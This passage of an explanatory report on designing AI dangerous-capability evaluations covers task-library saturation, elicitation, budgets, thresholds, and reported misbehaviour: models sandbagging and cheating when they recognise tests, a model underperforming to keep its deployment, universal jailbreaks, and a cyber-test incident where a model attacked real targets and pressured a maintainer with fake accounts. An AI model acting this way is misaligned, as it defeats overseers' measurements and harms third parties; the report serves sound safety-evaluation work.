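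Expanding the suite made the measurements more precise, lowering the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR warned at the same time that the newest models could already do nearly everything in the suite.

Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This overturned a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, she notes, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter.

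An interval that wide makes it hard to plan the next suite. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, new 160-hour tasks would last almost 18 months if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, but less than five months if it was 66 hours. A team should therefore start on its next batch of tasks while the current ones still give a precise measurement.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. In June it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to quickly find an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR (2026) reported that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.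 It based this judgement partly on other evidence, including information from Anthropic, and said that it would need more time and tests to be more confident.

The failures METR saw are useful for designing tasks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

METR published its next set of tests on 20 November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. The longer tasks made the leading models'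 time horizons measurable again, at about a working week. METR had needed almost ten months to update its January suite, which models had nearly saturated within a few weeks.

### Spacing the difficulty

The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide even though METR had 228 tasks, because most of them were too easy to show much about a model that strong. With the curve METR uses, the information from one attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success. That product is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.02 when it succeeds 98% of the time. One attempt at a task with even chances therefore gives as much information as about 13 attempts at a task the model nearly always passes.

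By the same calculation, a library of only extremely hard tasks would give poor warning. If every task takes 500 hours, models with horizons of five hours and 20 hours will both score close to zero, and the team will hardly notice that the horizon has quadrupled. By the time scores rise clearly, models may be close to the dangerous capability.

It is better to have each group of tasks take people twice as long as the one before, at about 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 hours. At current rates the best model would move up one group every 3.6 months, and there would always be a group at which it succeeds about half the time. To keep the same headroom, the team would have to add a new group at the top just as often.

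Each group needs enough tasks to estimate its pass rate precisely. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, the standard error of the pass rate is 16 percentage points with ten tasks and ten points with 25. Running the same ten tasks more often is a poor substitute for adding tasks, because a model can usually either do a given task or not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. A model's repeated attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only task length mattered. After the first few attempts at each task, another task therefore improves the estimate more than another attempt does.

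### What human hours leave out

Tasks spaced evenly by how long they take humans may not be evenly spaced in difficulty for a model. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Their curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but difficulty barely increased between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

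If a library had several groups of tasks in a flat region like this one, the groups would look well spaced, but models would start passing all of them at almost the same time. The team might mistake that for a sudden leap in ability. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the straight line, and the tasks they studied stop at about 30 hours. The lifetime formula depends on the line continuing well beyond that.

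A team can check whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI only on tasks that some models pass and others fail, because those results show how hard each task is for AI. For tasks that every model fails, human time is the best guide available, and it is often only an estimate. In METR's data, 29% of the task lengths came from an expert's judgement because METR had no valid human timing for those tasks.

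In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis under different assumptions to see how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

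This matters less for planning if all the human times are wrong by the same factor. The error then cancels out of the lifetime formula, which uses only the ratio of the hardest task to the current horizon. Errors that affect only the longest tasks do not cancel. If a team believes its hardest tasks take 160 hours and they actually take 70, the library's lifetime will be more than four months shorter than planned. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong. METR's public data isn't enough to check this.

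Outside software engineering, the time a task takes a person is also a weaker guide to how hard it is for AI models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI agents can use a computer as an office worker would. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. Many short tasks were hard because the agent had to read a screen accurately and respond to what it saw. Short, hard tasks cost little to build, but if they are hard only because of one weakness, such as misreading a screen, a single improvement could make a model pass most of them at once.

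Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection, based on OpenAI and Google figures on how their staff use AI. He compares the length of real tasks that models finish 80% of the time at the two companies with the length extrapolated from METR's data for the same models. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply.

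Naam compares real work with extrapolations, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolations. But METR agrees with the basic point. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, since each is self-contained and software can grade it, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Whether this matters to a warning system depends on the threat. Clean tasks are a fair stand-in for breaking into a computer network, which also has a clear test of success, but running a research programme is much messier. A team that used only clean tasks to watch for automated research would probably raise the alarm too early and find its tasks saturated while models still lacked the capability.

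### What long tasks cost

Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. That excludes the cost of writing the tasks, and METR typically uses twice as many people per task.

The cost of a task library rises as fast as its headroom. A library with ten tasks at each of the five lengths from 20 to 320 hours would need 12,400 hours for two attempts at every task, or nearly $4 million at the same hourly rate. The ten longest tasks would account for more than half of that. Each further doubling of task length would cost slightly more than all the shorter tasks together and extend the library's useful life by another 3.6 months.

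More money can pay for more people, but it can't make one attempt go faster. A 160-hour task takes a full-time expert a month, and several experts can't split it, because a task that splits easily is not really a long one. Models keep improving in the meantime. If a team waits for one complete human attempt before it uses a task, making the tasks longer eventually shortens the library's useful life. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and an expert works 160 hours a month. Beyond about 830 hours, each extra hour of task length then adds more time to the wait than to the period before models can complete the task.

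METR has also found long tasks hard to invent, whatever the budget. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours involves colleagues, customers or knowledge of earlier decisions, so it is hard to describe fully in a set of instructions. Fewer people are also able to finish tasks this long.

A warning library needs less human timing than METR's chart, because a single successful attempt is enough to show that a qualified person can do a task. Times matter only for predicting how long the library will last, and a rough estimate from two or three experts is often enough for that. Testers can also use projects that people have already finished for other reasons, such as the two unpublished research papers that Kirgis and colleagues gave to AI agents. A company could use its own completed projects and take the human times from its timesheets, though its staff knew the background and were probably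 faster than the newcomers METR hires.

### Harder without being longer

One way to get weeks of work into a single task is to have a model rebuild an existing program. Testers can then check the result by giving both versions the same input and comparing the outputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test of this kind called MirrorCode with METR's help. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, a job Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks.

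MirrorCode was a disappointing source of headroom. Models had partly saturated it before it was finished, and its tasks were less representative than those METR already had. Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, so rebuilding software that would take a person weeks was evidently much easier for it than other work of that length would have been. Cotra mentions similar cases, in which agents wrote a web browser or a C compiler. A complete specification and a constant supply of correct answers seem to remove much of what makes long projects hard. Such tasks may still be useful in a library meant to warn of a similar threat, such as copying a rival's software, but their length in human hours exaggerates how long models will keep failing them.

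A test can also stay useful for longer if it measures how well a model does, with no maximum score, and not only whether it succeeds. If the task is to make a program run as fast as possible, or to earn as much as possible in a simulated business, a stronger model can keep scoring higher after it has overtaken every human. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stop at 100%, but the test could have stayed informative after GPT-6 Astra if it had given extra credit for using fewer actions than people do.

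A drawback of open-ended scores is that nobody knows in advance which score means danger. Making a program run three times as fast is clearly better than making it run twice as fast, but neither is obviously a threshold. The team can anchor the scale by recording the best result experts achieve on the same task, or by finding out what score the dangerous act would require. Some scores also have a hidden ceiling. For example, a program can only be made so fast.

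Testers can use unsolved problems. Models can't have memorised the answers, and the difficulty isn't limited by what the testers can do themselves. Projects such as First Proof collect open questions in mathematics and pose them to AI systems.

Unsolved problems are hard to use as early warnings. A problem nobody has solved might be impossible, or might be easy for a model that combines ideas from two distant fields, so the team can't rank such problems by difficulty. Once a solution is published, later models may have been trained on it, and the problem is no longer useful for comparing them with earlier ones. The team can avoid this by running several generations of models on a new batch of problems the day it comes out. This shows how much models have improved, but it doesn't provide the long record of failures on the same tasks that a library is meant to provide. Open problems in mathematics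 are also only loosely related to most threats.

The remaining option is to use tasks that require judgement, where deciding what to do is the hard part and no program can check the answer. Newsroom America, retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes models' weakness at such tasks to how they are trained. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the result, but poorly where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

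Two of METR's November tests were hard for leading models that can finish a working week's worth of software engineering. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Judgement tasks are still hard enough to measure improvement in models, and for automated AI research they test something close to the likely bottleneck. But a result of zero useful designs doesn't show whether models are getting closer, and it depends on how strict the judges are. A team using such a task should have the judges score designs on a finer scale, and should mix in human designs without saying which are which. If the judges also reject most of the human designs, the models' zero is only weak evidence that they lack the skill.

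No one has a doubling time for judgement, so the lifetime formula can't be used to estimate how long judgement tasks will last. They could stay hard for years, or a new training method could let models saturate them within one generation. A team should not rely on them for every threat just because they are the hardest tasks available. A model could become very good at breaking into computers while still being poor at choosing research directions, and a library of only judgement tasks would give no warning of its hacking ability.

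### How long any fixed test can last

In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, forecast that if progress continued at the same rate, by the middle of 2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. The lifetime formula gives a similar answer for software. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 160 hours by the end of June 2027. Models would then solve at least half of any software test whose hardest tasks take a person less than a month of work.

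Judgement tasks are the most likely to stay hard as models improve. Some tests with very long tasks or uncapped scores may also remain useful, at least for measuring which model is better. But a test that can still rank models doesn't necessarily rule out dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails the hardest tasks may already be good enough to cause harm.

The same researcher raised a deeper problem that better tests can't remove. Any attempt to set a reassuring upper limit depends on the models really being below the dangerous level, and if progress continues, they eventually won't be. An accurate test will then rightly give no reassurance. Karnofsky's limit evaluation is meant for that point, when it is hard to tell whether models have reached the dangerous level or the test has simply become too easy.

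The alternatives to task libraries are slower or easier to dispute. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes months, and newer models are in use by the time it ends. Surveys of experts are quick, but outsiders have reason to distrust a developer's survey of its own staff. Outside auditors with access to a company's internal information could do better, but they would also want test results to examine.

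The case for paying for harder tests is still strong, even if each set lasts only a year. A $4 million library pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one $10 billion disaster, a damage figure from Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires, by 0.04 percentage points. This assumes that somebody acts on the warning. It also assumes that the tasks are ready in time, so a funder would do better to support a permanent team that adds harder tasks every few months than to pay for a large new benchmark each time the old one saturates.

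## Getting the model's best performance

When a model fails a hard task, the testers learn only that it failed with the instructions, tools and limits they gave it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and the performance a determined user could get.

How well a model can perform depends on who is using it. An amateur with a subscription can reword a prompt and try again, while a state that has stolen the model can also remove its safeguards and retrain it. The team should decide who the user is for each threat before testing, and then try every method available to that user. It makes sense to start with the cheap methods, because a bad prompt can waste an expensive run.

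### Prompts and agent software

Rewording the instructions takes almost no effort. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and restrictions they meet partway through long tasks. Telling an agent that the situation was a test made no significant difference. Telling it the right objective substantially raised its success rate, while telling it a wrong one substantially lowered it.

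Hsu and Arnesen were testing safe conduct, but a model that misunderstands the goal of a task will also do badly on a test of ability. The instructions should therefore state what counts as success and how much budget remains. A solved example from a different task can show what form the answer should take. If the instructions also suggest a method, the model may succeed more because of the testers' knowledge than its own.

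Improving the harness takes longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, spent two weeks improving one for hacking tasks. It rewrote the prompts, improved the tool the model uses to type commands, and changed the agent's design to suit longer work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) that an unoptimised one needed. AISI measured both gains on the tasks it used for tuning, so they may be somewhat smaller on other tasks.

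In ordinary software work, a better harness may add very little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two commercial coding agents with METR's own simpler software. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a basic loop in about half of the samples (50.7%). GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's usual harness in only 14.5%. Companies build these products for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, even though the tests had no user. The switch also caused the grading code to reject some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks.

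AISI saw the advantage of special harnesses shrink on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering. The best agents from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024 and by much less a year later, though saturation of the test could explain part of the decline. A team can probably start with a standard harness for coding tasks and save its own engineering for unusual settings, such as hacking or the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

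### Larger budgets

Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, so they can miss tasks it would solve with more. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, reports tests that allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

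UK AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* measures the effect as a time horizon, here the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that horizons measured at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so a team that tested only at the smaller budget would notice an ability about a year late.

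The budget also changes how fast models seem to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at the large budget. A 60% speedup would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. If a team uses small-budget results to estimate how long its task library will last, the library will run out sooner than expected.

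Extra tokens do not help on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a summary replaced their earlier work whenever it grew too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the usual limit in published results.

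| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

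The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The two software tests gained little, partly because their usual token limits were already high. Similarly, when METR raised Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its time horizon barely changed. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

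Longer tasks need higher token limits. "The Last Ones" is an AISI practice network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and models succeeded only when they were allowed at least 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. At the price of AISI's most expensive runs, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, far less than a week of a specialist's time. But five attempts at each of fifty tasks of that size would cost $300,000 for every new model.

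One long run can also replace several short ones. If the testers log when each success came, they can work out the score at any smaller budget and compare it with older results. These scores are only approximate when the agent knows how much budget it has left, because it may rush to submit something as the budget runs out.

### Many attempts and a way to check them

Retrying can make a rare success likely. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. At $10 a try, those 50 tries cost $500.

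The calculation works only if the 2% applies to that particular task. A model could score 2% on a library of 100 tasks by always solving two and never solving the other 98, in which case 50 tries at each task would not raise its score. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way, so real models are often closer to this second case. Testers should therefore estimate the success rate on each task before predicting how much repeated attempts would help.

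Recognising a right answer matters just as much. Someone who has 50 answers and no idea which is right can only pick one at random, which brings their chance of success back to 2%. Even a mediocre checker, one that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, improves those odds. About 6.7% of all answers pass the check, and about 27% of those are right. A user who tries up to 50 times and acts on the first answer to pass will succeed about 26% of the time.

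McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a checker helps real models. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even the smaller figure is generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, which assumes that somebody could identify the right one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

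A test should give the model the same kind of feedback and as many tries as a real attacker would have, and both depend on the threat. A hacker knows at once when a break-in works and can keep trying unless a failed attempt alerts the defenders, so a test that allows only one attempt would understate the danger. Someone growing a virus might wait weeks to learn whether the model's advice was sound, so a biology test that uses software to confirm every correct answer would exaggerate the danger.

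### Removing refusals and adding training

Anthropic used a low-refusal version of Claude Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to get such a version, unless the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. Anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from a model with public weights.

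Attackers can also get around the safeguards with jailbreaks. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it has tested. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a rough idea of how much safeguards can lower a score. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, because filters meant to stop hacking interfered with unrelated tasks. The loss is probably much larger on tasks written to resemble an attack.

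Extra training is usually the most expensive method. The testers fine-tune the model on tasks similar to those in the library, then test it on the library. If the model succeeds after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs thousands, the training may have taught it a new ability, which matters only if attackers could do the same training. Fine-tuning is hard for the longest tasks because the model needs successful examples to learn from, and no model has produced any. People would have to write them, or the testers could train the model on shorter versions of the tasks.

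METR's 2024 guidance expected that testers with access to a model's weights, or to a flexible fine-tuning service, could build significantly better agents. This possibility matters more now because progress increasingly comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. A model that failed the library's tasks in spring could pass them in autumn with no change to its initial training, so the team should retest after major updates as well as new releases.

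### Estimating the remaining gap

Plotting the score against the budget shows whether more spending would help. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues turn this into a number:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log10(2)

The result is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold budget if the latest trend continued. They call this growth weak when it is below one point. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks make 355 runs, so growth is weak if at most one run first succeeded in the second half of its budget. At 50 million tokens, all ten models tested on those tasks were still improving too fast for their growth to count as weak.

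This rule can mislead a team whose library contains only failures, because a score that stays at zero is also flat. On The Last Ones, the number of complete break-ins would have stayed at zero until 30 million tokens. The team should plot partial progress instead, such as how many of that network's 32 steps the model completed. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, which is some evidence that it had reached its limit in that harness.

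A flat curve can also mean that the harness is poor, and a second team is the best check on that. It should work without seeing the first team's prompts or software. The overlap between their successes gives a rough estimate of how many tasks neither team has solved, by the method ecologists use to count animals they have not caught. If one team gets the model to solve *a* tasks, the other *b*, and *c* of those are the same, the number the model could solve is about

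*a* × *b* ÷ *c*

If one team gets the model to solve 12 tasks and another gets it to solve 10, with 8 in common, the estimate is that the model can solve 15 tasks, of which the teams have found 14. If only 3 are in common, the estimate rises to 40, of which they have found 19. Teams that work in similar ways will tend to solve the same tasks, which makes the estimate too low.

The most realistic evidence comes after release, when thousands of users look for better methods. Users can't run the team's private task library, so the team has to rerun the old model on it with the best methods they publish. If this raises the pass rate from 4% to 15%, the team underestimated the rate by 11 percentage points at release. It should expect a similar error with the next model and can allow for that when it sets its safety buffer. A delay of a few months is acceptable for setting that buffer, but the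 results come too late for the release decision on the old model.

A team can stop testing once it has confirmed enough successes to justify a warning. It needs to do more extensive work only if the model keeps failing. METR's 2024 guidance aimed for a level of effort that a small experienced team could manage within a month. The team can reasonably stop when partial progress has levelled off, a second team has found little further improvement, and a review of failed runs finds no mistake that a better prompt or tool would easily fix. If the release date comes first, the team should describe the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

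AISI and Irregular propose another stopping point, the budget at which the average cost per success is lowest. That budget suits a criminal who wants many cheap break-ins, but it is too low for ruling out a rare catastrophe. If attempts that cost $2 succeed 20% of the time and attempts that cost $10 succeed 28% of the time, each success costs $10 at the lower budget and about $36 at the higher one. A team that stopped at $2 would miss the hardest successes, which a state would willingly pay for.

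The report on a test should let readers judge how hard the testers tried. It should give the model's score at several budgets, the limits on tokens, turns and time, the number of attempts, and the feedback the model received. It should also say which harness and model version the testers used, which safeguards were on, how many weeks they spent on elicitation, and which methods they left out.

### Models that recognise a test

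Strong prompts and large budgets help less if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested, writing in one, "I think you're testing me". Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

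By November 2026 Anthropic was also examining the model's internal activity. An AI investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript of a behaviour audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of being tested is linked to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 13%, which counted only suspicions the model put into words.

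*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these numbers from Anthropic's system card and criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair because, by Anthropic's own definition, awareness affected a choice in each of those transcripts, and readers need to know whether those choices made the model look safer than it is.

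Outsiders have tried a simple version of the missing measurement. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a test environment that tempts models to cheat. Cheating by Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2, fell from 34% of runs to 7%. Cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

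The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that mentioning a test makes no significant difference, but peralice's sentence also told the model what the test was measuring. Hsu and Arnesen found that a stated objective does change behaviour. They also found that all six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so awareness of a test does not always improve a model's results.

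All of these experiments measured conduct. The team running a task library needs to know whether a model that recognises a test also tries less hard. The team can check by running the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as possible, and comparing pass rates. This requires tasks that the model sometimes passes, because if it scores zero on both versions, the comparison can't show whether it tried less hard on one of them.

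AISI's own tests confirmed that models can also underperform on purpose when prompted to. AISI's methods for detecting this became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures resemble real mistakes. When AISI wrote its *Trends Report*, it had seen no model do this unprompted during testing. A 2026 overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Apollo Research has since seen Meta's Muse Spark underperform to avoid losing its deployment.

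Even a small chance that a model would fail on purpose weakens every failure as evidence. In the earlier example, a failed test lowered the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.7%, assuming that only 5% of dangerous models would fail. If 10% of the dangerous models that could pass would fail on purpose, the chance after a failure is about 2%, nearly three times as high. Repeating the test doesn't lower it, because such a model would fail every time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that its models may recognize evaluations more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than the company believes.

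### Tests that affected real people

The conditions that bring out a model's best performance also make a test more dangerous. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing models on a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

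Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

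Evaluation awareness also played a part here. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. So testers can't rely on a model to judge where the exercise ends, and have to enforce that boundary in the network.

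AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. After the disclosures about behaviour in cyber tests, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low".

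These precautions are sensible, but they widen the elicitation gap because real attackers have internet access. A team can recover part of the lost performance by giving the model a stored copy of the web pages and software it is likely to need, on an isolated network. The team still can't test tasks that depend on live services or real people, and it should list them as untested. It also has to rerun the previous model under the new conditions. Otherwise, the loss of internet access could cancel out a real improvement in the next model, and the library would give no warning.

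## Setting the alarm level

A team should decide in advance how many passed tasks will trigger a response, who must act, and what they must do. Suppose a new model passes three of the 40 tasks that every earlier model failed, and the results arrive two weeks before a planned release. If the team hasn't already chosen a number, it will face strong pressure to decide that three isn't enough to act on.

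### The alert level and the tripwire

A developer must have stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches a tripwire capability. The alert level is a test result set well below the tripwire. When a model reaches it, the developer must start preparing those safeguards or testing more closely. A model at the alert level is probably still safe to release, but its successor may not be, and safeguards can take months to build.

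METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, asks developers to publish two scores. The "early warning threshold" is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. A model that scores between the two may or may not have the capability and needs closer testing.

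In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training if a test set off the alarm before the next level of safeguards was ready, and then to find out whether the alarm was justified. If the test was too sensitive, Anthropic would write a new one and update the policy before training resumed. If the model was close to having the dangerous capability, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model already had the capability, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them.

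The people who run the tests should not be the ones who decide about the release. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering this separation because it protects testers from project pressures, and it adds that the decision-makers need enough authority to stop a release. For an organisation that builds its own models, a workable plan might look like this:

| | Alert level | Tripwire capability |
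|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A preset number of passes | The model passes the limit evaluation, or nobody can rule the capability out |
| Who must act | The head of testing | An executive who can stop the release |
| Within a day | Tell the executive and the safeguards team | Halt the release and restrict access to the model |
| Within four weeks | Finish closer tests and start building safeguards | Show that security matches the model's capabilities, or stop further development |
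| Who can cancel it | The executive, in writing | The board, after an outside review |

The four-week limit for security comes from METR's template. Without a deadline, an alert can stay under review until the model is on sale. An outside organisation can't stop a release, so its plan should name the people it will contact at the developer and in government. The organisation should also ask the developer beforehand how it will respond to an alert.

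### Why the rule comes before the test

Once people know the result, they can usually find a reason to discount it. If a model passed three of 40 tasks, they might say that one of the three had a loophole or that the model was lucky. These objections are sometimes right, but people who want to release the model will look much harder for faults in the three passes than in the 37 failures.

The written rule should fix the tasks, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and define a pass. It should also list the only acceptable reasons for discounting a pass, such as cheating or a broken grader. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A team can check this by asking two colleagues to apply the rule to invented results. If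 they disagree about whether the alarm has gone off, the rule needs rewriting.

The Frontier Model Forum sees a drawback in setting the method in advance, because testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it, and a rigid plan could force them to trust a bad test. But a team can correct the rule for the next model and still keep the current alert in place, unless somebody outside the release team agrees to cancel it. A mistaken alert usually leads to a few weeks of extra testing.

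### How many passes should set off the alarm

An alarm can go off when nothing has changed, or stay silent when something has. To see how likely each mistake is, take 40 independent tasks and suppose an unchanged model has a 1% chance of passing each, because some tasks got into the library through bad luck. The chance of exactly *k* passes on *n* tasks is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

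Here *p* is the chance of passing one task and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from *n*. The unchanged model passes no tasks 66.9% of the time, one task 27.0% of the time, two tasks 5.3% of the time, and three or more about 0.75% of the time. A better model with a 10% chance on each task passes at least three about 78% of the time.

| Alarm at | Unchanged model sets it off | Improved model sets it off |
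|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 6.1% | 92% |
| 3 passes | 0.75% | 78% |
| 4 passes | 0.07% | 58% |

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. An organisation that watches five threats, with 40 tasks for each, and tests four times a year runs 20 tests a year. Its chance of at least one false alarm in that year is 14% if the alarm is set at three passes and 71% if it is set at two.

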